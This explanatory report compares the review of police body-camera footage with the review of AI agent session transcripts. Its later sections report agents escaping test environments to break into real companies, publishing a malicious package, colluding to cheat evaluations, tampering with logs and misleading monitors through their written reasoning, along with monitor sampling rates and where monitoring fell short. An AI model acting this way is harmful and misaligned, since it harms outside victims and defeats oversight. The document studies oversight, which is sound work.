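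Families depend even more on what the police decide to release. In September 2017 New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards, who was standing in his rented room with a small folding knife. It was the first killing by the city's police recorded on a body camera. A week later the department published a compilation of footage from four officers, and the commissioner praised their restraint. Umansky and Farooq (2023), in *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras*, report that Richards's father watched footage at the district attorney's office and did not think it showed that the shooting was unavoidable. He later learned that the department had not released all the footage.

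## Software that transcribes, searches and ranks footage

Random review rarely finds serious misconduct because supervisors choose recordings without knowing what is in them. Several companies and universities have built software that processes every recording and flags some for a person to review. Lawyers use similar tools to navigate the footage in a single case.

### From sound to a ranked list

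Most of the products analyze the audio. Speech recognition software produces a rough transcript, other programs trained on large amounts of text correct it, and the system then searches for chosen words and patterns, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). The software also has to separate the speakers, because "there's a gun" means something different when an officer searching a car says it than when the driver does.

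Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, worked with the police in Rochester, New York, to build a system that transcribes and analyzes body-camera audio using freely available software. It cuts the audio into 30-second pieces because the 15-second pieces they tried first broke up conversations. One model separates the voices into tracks, Whisper (OpenAI's speech recognition model) transcribes each track, and the system joins the transcripts. A language model then picks out signs of respect, reassurance or attempts to calm someone down.

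With a transcript, a lawyer can search for a word such as "consent" and jump to that point in the video. An office with thousands of recordings may prefer a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled. It sorts recordings into groups or gives each one a score, and staff then start with the highest-scoring recordings and work down until they run out of time.

### What a transcript leaves out

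The camera sits on the officer's chest, so it records the officer's voice better than anyone else's. In Rochester, the software transcribed routine traffic stops well but did poorly when three or more people talked at once. In recordings of over half an hour, it sometimes began to mix up the speakers. Shouting and sirens added errors, so the transcripts were least reliable for the incidents that supervisors most want to review.

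Researchers measure such mistakes with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, tested three models on Baltimore police radio, and the best had an average error rate of 48 per cent. Radio messages are short and noisy, so the software should usually make fewer errors on body-camera audio. But in the radio test it most often missed the words that officers use in codes, including "10", "4" and "adam" (for the letter A), and a search for those words would miss many of the messages that contain them.

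Errors also vary with the speaker. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems on non-police recordings and found average error rates of 20 per cent for African American speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. If the same gap holds in police footage, a search will miss more of what Black civilians say, and the microphone's position already makes civilians harder to transcribe. An English keyword search may miss Spanish speech altogether unless the software also translates.

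Some of the most important events make no sound, so a transcript can miss them. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose co-authors include Axon staff, reports that transcripts overlook physical interactions and objects in the scene. In the Baltimore case, Officer Pinheiro hid the drugs during the 30 silent seconds at the start of his video. A transcript would have begun with him announcing that he was going to check the alley, which supported his story.

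### What lawyers gain

In June 2021 Colin Stolle, the chief prosecutor in Virginia Beach, told the state's body-camera workgroup that his office had successfully tested Axon's transcription software. According to minutes published by the Virginia Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security, he estimated that it saved 30 per cent of viewing time and put the cost for his city at about $75,000. He had earlier projected 14,000 hours of video a year, so the software would save 4,200 hours, or the casework time of almost three lawyers.

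The minutes do not record how Stolle arrived at 30 per cent. The calculation also assumes that lawyers would otherwise watch all the footage, but Virginia's time study suggests they watch much less. A lawyer who now skips most of the footage might not save any time with a transcript, but could use one to review recordings that would otherwise go unopened.

Transcription software seems to have changed the outcome of a sexual assault case in Dane County, Wisconsin. Jessa Nicholson Goetz, the defence lawyer, received 40 hours of police video before the trial and put it through JusticeText, review software for defence lawyers. After reading a few transcripts, she found the lead investigator telling the main witness that he was trying to speak vaguely because "I don't want this on record". The judge dismissed the case in March 2024, ruling that the investigator's actions had irreparably damaged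 the defence. Nicholson Goetz told MIT Technology Review that without the software the trial would have gone ahead.

The case suited the software well because the evidence was something an officer said near his own microphone. The defence also had a reason to look, since Nicholson Goetz's co-counsel had already noticed inconsistencies in how the investigator described his use of the camera.

Tracy Paner, the chief public defender in Richmond, Virginia, described a more ordinary use on a panel that JusticeText (2021) summarised on its website. In one search-warrant case, she had to watch nine of 11 videos before she saw anybody find drugs. Officers usually say something when they find drugs, so a transcript search might have taken her straight to that moment. She would still have had to watch what came before, as Pinheiro's case shows. Paner was already a JusticeText customer when the company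 publicised her comments.

### Adding the picture

Newer models process images and sound together, so they could in principle catch a silent act. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested several of these models on 27 British police recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each model had to list events from a set of 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times, and to transcribe the speech and label the speakers.

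The best system, which the researchers had built themselves, got only 5.7 per cent of the words wrong. But it credited 27.7 per cent of the lines to the wrong kind of speaker, and a record that attributes an officer's threat to the suspect could do more harm than no record. The footage also did not support 13.6 per cent of the events the system reported. The weakest system got 47.6 per cent of speakers and 29.5 per cent of events wrong.

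The systems also missed events. Mustafa and Husain used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the real events and reports few false ones. Their system scored 63.1 out of 100 overall and 49.7 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise. News outlets had published 24 of the 27 recordings, so some models may have seen the footage in training, which would raise their scores. The publishers' editing could have lowered the scores. With so few recordings, the differences between the better systems may not be meaningful.

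The Rochester project has since moved to this kind of model too. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes its new system, which labels each 30-second clip "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch" and scores how unusual it is. The software runs on the department's own computers because the footage contains personal information. To test it, two trained people rated 500 clips without seeing the software's labels.

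One reviewer thought 278 clips were worth reviewing. The other chose only 59, all but three of which were also on the first reviewer's list. Despite this disagreement, the software's ranking was useful. The first reviewer considered 15 of the 25 clips that the software scored as most unusual (60 per cent) a high priority, compared with 18 per cent of all 500 clips.

The labels worked much less well as a filter. Someone who skipped every "Boring" clip would have missed 147 of the first reviewer's 278, including 42 of the 90 she considered high priority, and about 25 of the stricter reviewer's 59. Keita and colleagues therefore use the labels only to decide what to watch first. The police department does not yet use the system day to day.

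The reviewers' disagreement makes it harder to interpret any claim that software finds a given percentage of important footage. In an informal session, department staff interested in tactics saw nothing in common between two recordings, while those interested in procedure saw that both showed a driver refusing to get out during a traffic stop. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer would probably differ at least as much.

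### Finding New York's unreported stops

The strongest evidence that ranking helps comes from New York, where the court had already paid people to watch a large set of recordings. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt and Camp (2026) describe working with a Stanford-based group to test whether software could find stops that officers had not reported. The group trained classifiers on 2,858 encounters that retired judges or the court monitor's team had assessed, according to Vital City, a New York policy journal.

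Using only what officers and civilians said, the classifiers distinguished stops from lower-level encounters with 72 to 91 per cent accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026). Reviewers who watched the quarter of the footage that the software ranked highest would have found more than half of the unreported stops that the manual audits had found. A random quarter would contain about a quarter of them, so the ranking roughly doubles the number found per hour of viewing. Up to half of the unreported stops would remain in the unwatched footage.

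The group also used the same transcripts to examine how officers ask for permission to search. *The Study*, by Voigt, Camp and colleagues, covers 1,770 encounters from 2023 in which officers had recorded asking for consent and the group could find the video. The word "consent" came up in fewer than 13 per cent of them. Officers often asked something like "Do you mind if I check?", which a person might not recognise as a request they could refuse.

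Transcription mistakes matter less for counts like these than for searches. Molloy and colleagues took Baltimore recordings that people had already transcribed and compared the human transcripts with the software's for a fifth of them. They used the differences to correct the software's word counts for the rest, without using the human transcripts of those recordings. This gave statistically reliable estimates for 56 per cent of the police terms they studied, compared with 43 per cent for software alone and 27 per cent for the human transcripts of that fifth alone. The correction can show that the software undercounts a word by, say, a third, but it cannot show which recordings contain the missed words, which is what a defence lawyer needs to know.

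### Ten thousand videos, fifty that matter

Suppose a police department has 10,000 videos, 50 of which show something important. Software flags 40 of those 50 (80 per cent) and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 9,950 (5 per cent). If people watch only the flagged videos, they watch about 540, of which about 7 per cent are important, and miss 10 important ones.

Whether this is a good result depends on the alternative. At ten minutes a video, watching 540 takes about 90 hours, while watching all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. A random selection of 540 would include only about three of the 50 important videos. But the reviewers would watch 12 or 13 irrelevant videos for each important one, and may pay less attention over time.

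The share of flagged videos that matter depends heavily on how common such videos are, even if the software's error rates stay the same.

| Important videos in 10,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged videos that matter | Important videos never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 500 | 0.8% | 1 |
| 50 | about 540 | 7% | 10 |
| 500 | about 875 | 46% | 100 |

For this reason, a classifier that performs well on audited encounters may work less well on a whole archive. The monitor found stops in about 13 per cent of the recordings that New York officers had labelled Level 2, but in only 1 per cent of the Level 1 recordings, which make up most of the archive. If a classifier correctly identified 80 per cent of stops and 80 per cent of other encounters, only about 4 per cent of the Level 1 recordings it flagged as stops would be stops.

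Checking what the software missed is also difficult. In the first example, the 9,460 or so unflagged videos include the ten important ones. A reviewer who watched 300 of them at random would have only about a 27 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. Finding none would show that fewer than about 1 per cent of the unflagged videos matter, but that could still be more than 90 videos.

The videos that ranking software misses will probably have things in common. If the software works from speech, it will tend to miss recordings that are quiet, noisy or in other languages. Running the same software next year would miss the same kinds of video. A random review gives every recording an equal chance of being watched, so a department that uses ranking software still has a reason to watch a few at random.

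### Do officers behave better when software reviews them?

Police departments often buy this software to change how officers talk to people. The best-known product is Truleo, made by a Chicago company. It analyses the audio of every recording for things such as profanity, interruptions, force and muted cameras. Supervisors choose what it flags, and it scores how professional officers sound. The company's co-founder, Anthony Tassone, told MIT Technology Review that a company study in Alameda, California, found a 36 per cent fall in the use of force. At the time, nobody outside the company had completed an evaluation.

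Researchers have since run randomised trials in two large American agencies, with chance deciding who got the software. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, published in *Criminology* in May 2026, reports the results. In a department under a consent decree, officers had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. In an agency without outside oversight, officers had more highly professional interactions. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. But a different measure improved in each agency, so neither trial clearly confirmed the other.

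The department under the consent decree was probably Aurora, Colorado. Arnold Ventures' *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review* describes the foundation's grant to the University of South Carolina for a trial in Colorado and South Carolina. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that researchers from that university and Clemson University found a 57 per cent drop in profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language among 220 Aurora officers over six months, but the percentage alone does not show how many incidents there were to begin with.

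*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports another trial, in the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments in Arizona. Officers randomly chosen to have Truleo's software for six months were more likely than the others to receive high professionalism ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the two departments. The combined results weakened once the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes: force, complaints, stops, arrests, citations and professionalism. Each additional outcome makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

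The Arizona professionalism ratings also came from Truleo itself. Officers who know what the software rewards can learn to say it, which would raise their scores whether or not the people they stopped felt better treated. Use-of-force figures are a better test because they are harder to improve this way.

Ratings of respect also depend on who gives them. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) had 27 people rate officers and drivers in Los Angeles traffic stops. Some had worked in law enforcement, some had been arrested or jailed, and most had done neither. A rater's group significantly predicted the ratings, while age, gender and race did not. Any single professionalism score therefore reflects somebody's view of good policing. Only two of the raters had been arrested or jailed, so the study provides little evidence about that group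 in general.

Researchers have tested one other commercial product, TrustStat, against human judgement. Made by the Dallas company Polis Solutions, it analyses speech, movement and facial expressions. A team in Virginia Beach had watched hundreds of clips to find out whether a de-escalation course improved how officers communicated, and then ran the same footage through TrustStat. *Artificial intelligence in police research* reports that officers who kept repeating commands got lower scores for respect, with a correlation of −0.38. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the two methods agreed only loosely.

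Trained officers did better under both methods, but on different measures. The human reviewers found that trained officers repeated commands less and were more likely to start a personal conversation, while TrustStat gave them higher scores for respect, calm and tone. Polis Solutions sold both the course and the software, so the software may give higher scores to the style that the course teaches. The company declined to explain how it calculates the scores, citing trade secrets.

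### Who uses it, and who has stopped

About 30 police departments were using Truleo in early 2024, the company told ProPublica. Paterson, New Jersey, paid around $50,000 a year for it after the state took over its police department. New York City began a trial in October 2023 that was due to cover 1,000 of its roughly 36,000 officers. In Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, which has 14 officers, the chief gets an email at six every evening listing incidents to check. He told MIT Technology Review that his department's required spot checks cover only about 1 per cent of its stored video, and that he had found no bad behaviour.

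Departments have dropped the software for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. Seattle's police ended their trial of Truleo in early 2023 "in light of reactions" to news coverage, according to a police official quoted in Axios's *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). The police union had accused the department of spying on its members. The city council later set aside $250,000 for the software, but the department had not resumed using it when NPR published *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*. Truleo had flagged a recording in which a Seattle officer mocked a woman's death.

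In Vallejo, California, officers and their union also objected, complaining of inaccuracies and labour violations. The dispute hastened the departure of the chief who had brought the software in. Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse months before researchers published the 57 per cent drop.

Departments that keep the software rarely publish what it finds. Tassone told ProPublica that pressure from unions and police management kept most from doing so, although Alameda had released some results. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by law professors and policy lawyers, calls for independent tests of the claimed benefits. It also argues that the public rather than the police should own the footage, so that outside researchers and oversight bodies could run the software themselves.

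### May a lawyer rely on a search?

For more than a decade, civil courts have allowed lawyers to rely on software to search large collections of documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved its use on about three million emails in an employment case. Under the approved method, people would check the software by reading a random sample of the documents it ranked as irrelevant.

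The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI similarly advises that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all after checking some of the summaries against the contracts and finding them accurate. The opinion is advice rather than law, and contracts, unlike footage, are already text. A lawyer would have to test a body-camera tool on recordings like those in the case, since one that works on traffic stops may fail on a street fight.

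A prosecutor has less room to rely on software, because *Brady* makes good faith irrelevant. If an office withholds a video that would have helped the accused, it is no defence that a search found nothing useful in it. The Virginia workgroup's legal advisers thought prosecutors could not delegate the review even to paralegals, so they would presumably object to software. Offices that hand over all their footage are safer under *Skilling* and *Warshak*, whether or not they have searched it.

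The defence lawyer's duty is to investigate reasonably, which leaves more room for using search software. A lawyer could defend a decision to read every transcript, watch the arrest and the police search in full, and skip an hour of an officer waiting for a tow truck. In a possession case, it would be much harder to defend searching the transcripts for "drugs" and watching only the matching clips, because the question is often what happened before anyone spoke.

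Mustafa and Husain propose that people check every result from such video software against the footage before it enters a record. This catches false reports but not omissions. To look for omissions, someone has to watch footage that the software did not flag. For a single case of average size in Milwaukee, a lawyer could watch a sample of that footage in an evening.

Police use of this software may also affect disclosure. Under *Kyles*, prosecutors are responsible for favourable evidence known to the police. If police software has flagged a stored file and emailed a supervisor, it is harder to argue that the police don't know what is in it. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask for the flags and scores along with the video. Truleo has "no idea what happens downstream from our technology," Tassone told MIT Technology Review.

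## Organisations that record every AI agent session

Companies that use AI agents also keep far more recordings than their staff can read. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer, such as running code or opening web pages. The software that runs the agent normally saves those actions as they happen, and the result is called an agent session recording. Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of how it checks these recordings. In 2026 it discovered serious incidents in recordings it already had.

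### What a recording contains

Most of a session recording is text, which developers call a transcript. It begins with the instructions given to the agent. The rest is a sequence of the model's written reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their results, such as an error message or the contents of a file. An agent that works by clicking on a screen also receives screenshots, and an organisation can store those or a video of the screen. A text search will miss anything shown only in the images, just as it misses body-camera footage of officers searching someone without speaking.

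Agent sessions can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its agents had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part. In one, the agent first came across the company it would attack at its 1,816th action, so someone reading from the beginning would have had to get through 1,815 actions first.

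Those were unusually demanding tests, but Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its staff often gave its Mythos Preview model ordinary work lasting hours or a day. Sessions will probably get longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "improving rapidly" in the title of a recent report.

### Who reads the transcripts

Software does nearly all the reading of agent sessions at Anthropic. The table shows what that software, a Claude model, checked in work that the company's own staff gave to agents, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update.

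| Staff use of AI | What the software read | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent tools, when the model reasons at length | The model's output | All |
| Other sessions with reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Common agent tools, when the model takes an action | Instructions and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Instructions and output | 0.2% |
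| All traffic | Instructions and output | A further 0.02% |

The fuller check also covered everything the output-only check flagged. Most sessions contain many actions, so even a 25 per cent sample included most of the instructions that agents in the common tools received.

The fuller check flagged about 1 per cent of the traffic it read. A second program discarded 95 per cent of those flags, mostly as false alarms, and summarised the rest. For every million exchanges, that would leave about 500 of 10,000 flags. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week across both checks, roughly the number of body-camera videos that two or three Chicago police districts were supposed to review.

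The company tested the second program by hiding five staged transcripts in a day's traffic, and it passed four of them to the researchers. The first program flagged two real incidents in which an agent accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second program concentrated on dangers the company considered more serious.

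Outsiders also see some of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation.

### Four break-ins in the stored transcripts

The April monitoring did not cover most tests of new models, although the company stored the transcripts of most of them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations.

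In these tests, an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

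No live alert had stopped the agents, and no victim had complained. The earliest runs dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned what its agent had done only through its own search.

That search was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic had used to pick out the relevant runs overlooked a set of them. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to examine, staff found a fourth incident, from January. The company then used software to search about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model read the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that contained them. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

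No police department or law office could do this by hand. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take one Virginia prosecutor about 5,600 years of casework time. Reading a small random sample would not have worked well either. People reading 50 of the original 141,006 runs a week for a year would have had only about a one in ten chance of picking any of the six.

However, software can search every session only for things somebody has thought to look for. A search for web addresses, for example, would miss an agent that lied about its results without leaving its test environment.

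The police cases suggest how organisations will handle these archives, and the 2026 incidents allow a first test of those predictions. The test is limited because most of the evidence comes from one company's account of itself, and a company that publishes less may have a different track record.

### Recording first, review later

Virginia's cities and counties bought body cameras before anyone had agreed who would pay for lawyers to watch the footage. If AI companies behave the same way, they will store their agents' sessions long before they check them properly.

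Anthropic kept the transcripts of its tests but generally ran automatic checks on only a sample of them, after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It watched some high-risk tests live.

The delay may be much shorter for agents, because a company can run a program on more transcripts far faster than a county can hire lawyers. By the end of August, Anthropic had paused its security tests of unreleased models and built software that blocks an agent's escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also extended its after-the-fact checks to most other internal use of its strongest agents. Virginia took five years to get from its first workgroup to a staffing formula that counted time spent on video.

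The company would be a counterexample if it kept to its new practice of putting checks in place before each new kind of test begins. Evidence from organisations that have not had a public incident would be more persuasive. If they usually start checking a new kind of agent on the day they start recording it, and the checks keep up as use grows, the comparison with Virginia is wrong.

Some sessions are never recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of an Anthropic document, describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started a helper agent, which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

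### Many agents at once

A 45-minute traffic stop in Durango could leave the prosecutor with four hours of video, because every officer and every car was recording. Recordings of AI agents multiply in a similar way when one agent starts several others or a company runs hundreds at once.

In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to review, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Working eight hours a day, the three investigators would have had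 under seven minutes per transcript and no time for the messages, so they must have relied on software or read selectively.

Leaving out a transcript can also lose more information than leaving out a police recording. The four hours of Durango footage mostly show the same 45 minutes from different angles. But agents working in parallel do different things, and the reason for one agent's action may be in a message that another agent wrote.

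The number of recordings does not reliably predict how long people spend on them. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended, although the break-ins happened in only seven runs, each by a single agent. METR will have wider access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The time also depends on the question. Finding out what an agent did may take an hour with a good search tool, but working out why took Anthropic a series of experiments.

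Investigators could test the prediction by recording how many hours they spend on each incident and how many agents were involved. If an incident with 50 agents usually took no longer to understand than an incident with one, software would have removed the problem that Durango's lawyers face.

### What makes somebody look

Police supervisors usually open footage after a complaint or a use of force. In Jackson County, Florida, complaints from drivers helped start the inquiry into a deputy who planted drugs.

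People harmed by AI agents may be less able to complain than people wronged by police. A driver knows if the drugs police find in her car are not hers, but a company may never notice that an agent has copied part of its database. An organisation that waited for complaints about its agents would probably hear about fewer problems than a police department does.

Several of Anthropic's incidents were found outside routine checks. Another company's disclosure prompted the July search, and the missing jobs led to the discovery of the unlogged agent.

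Routine checks do find problems without a complaint, which random review in Chicago had little chance of doing. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it detected the unexpected behaviour itself. Anthropic writes in its April update that its monitoring software flagged several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

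A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. New York's police supervisors similarly approved stops that outside reviewers considered unlawful.

To test this prediction, organisations would have to publish how they first learned of each incident, whether from a live alert, a routine check, an outside report or a later search. The prediction would be wrong if live alerts and routine checks accounted for most incidents. These records would omit undetected incidents, so someone would also need to examine a random sample of unflagged sessions.

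### The agent's own account

Lawyers read the police report before watching the video, and sometimes instead of watching it. Police supervisors in New York may have approved stops based on the officer's written reason. Readers of AI agent transcripts face a stronger temptation to rely on the written account, because the agent writes much of the recording as well as any report on its work. At Anthropic, a program summarises suspicious sessions for researchers, who may also rely on the summary instead of reading the full text.

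Anthropic made a mistake of this kind. In July it reported that its agents had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, as the agents had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote.

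The company also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. One program would probably have missed the most serious one, the malicious package, because the agent's written reasoning misled it. Newer software that blocks escape attempts caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

A reader can check the agent's account against the rest of the transcript. The software running the agent records its tool calls and their results, much as a camera records a search whatever the officer later writes. Christina Pumphrey, the junior prosecutor in Florida, exposed planted drugs by comparing a deputy's sworn reports with his videos. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the rest of the session. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real than the agent had been during the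 attack.

Researchers can also rerun part of an agent session, which is impossible with a traffic stop. They restart the agent from a chosen point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it behaves differently. When they added clues that the attack on the real company was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Similar changes made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. This method shows what a model tends to do in a situation, which may not explain why it acted as it did the first time.

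All of this depends on an intact recording. Most body-camera systems prevent officers from deleting their files, and AI agents should likewise be unable to alter or delete their session logs. Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs.

Some evidence suggests that summaries and automatic scores can be good enough. For two other kinds of monitoring, during training and in behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods independent of the software's scores. A more direct test would have people read complete transcripts, including the tool calls, without seeing any summary. If they found no important event missing from the summaries, relying on summaries would be reasonable. The sample would have to be large because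 serious incidents are rare.

### When an unread recording counts against its owner

For more than five years, Minneapolis held video of Derek Chauvin kneeling on two people. It then paid almost $9 million to settle their lawsuits. An AI company could face a similar argument that it had the evidence but did not look at it.

The legal pressure is weaker than in a criminal case. *Brady* binds prosecutors, but no similar rule requires a company to search its agents' transcripts for evidence that would help somebody else. Civil courts can still order a company to hand over stored records. In November 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones,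 but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. These were chats with the public, but the same rules of civil discovery would apply to agent transcripts in a lawsuit over a break-in.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants, to log events automatically. The companies that supply and use those systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Many agents, including those that only write a company's software, fall outside that class. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but its logging rules do not specify how much of the logs a person must read.

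A victim could use monitoring records much as a defence lawyer could use the flags on police video. If one of the mass deletions that Anthropic's software flagged had damaged a customer's work, the customer could cite the flag. After the July incidents, Anthropic volunteered a similar admission about its tests, writing that both it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

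Having no recording can be worse. Anthropic cannot show that the agent that deleted the cluster jobs made an honest mistake. In another case, from May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting left contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. It also stopped the system from recording which requests the filters would have flagged, but the stored text gave the company some reassurance.

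Anthropic still had the conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model later read every message the contractors had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to rud.is, only 62 of the flagged transcripts were not part of deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

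Companies therefore have reasons both to keep recordings and to delete them. The blog reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks show up only across many requests. Some of those customers had chosen to have nothing kept. Keeping data longer gives the company more to search after an incident, but also more that it could be asked to hand over in a lawsuit.

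The prediction would be wrong if courts and regulators considered only what an agent did, and never whether its owner had read the transcripts. A few decided cases about agents would be enough to start testing the prediction. A settlement like the one in Minneapolis would be weaker evidence, because no judge would have ruled on whether the company should have read them.
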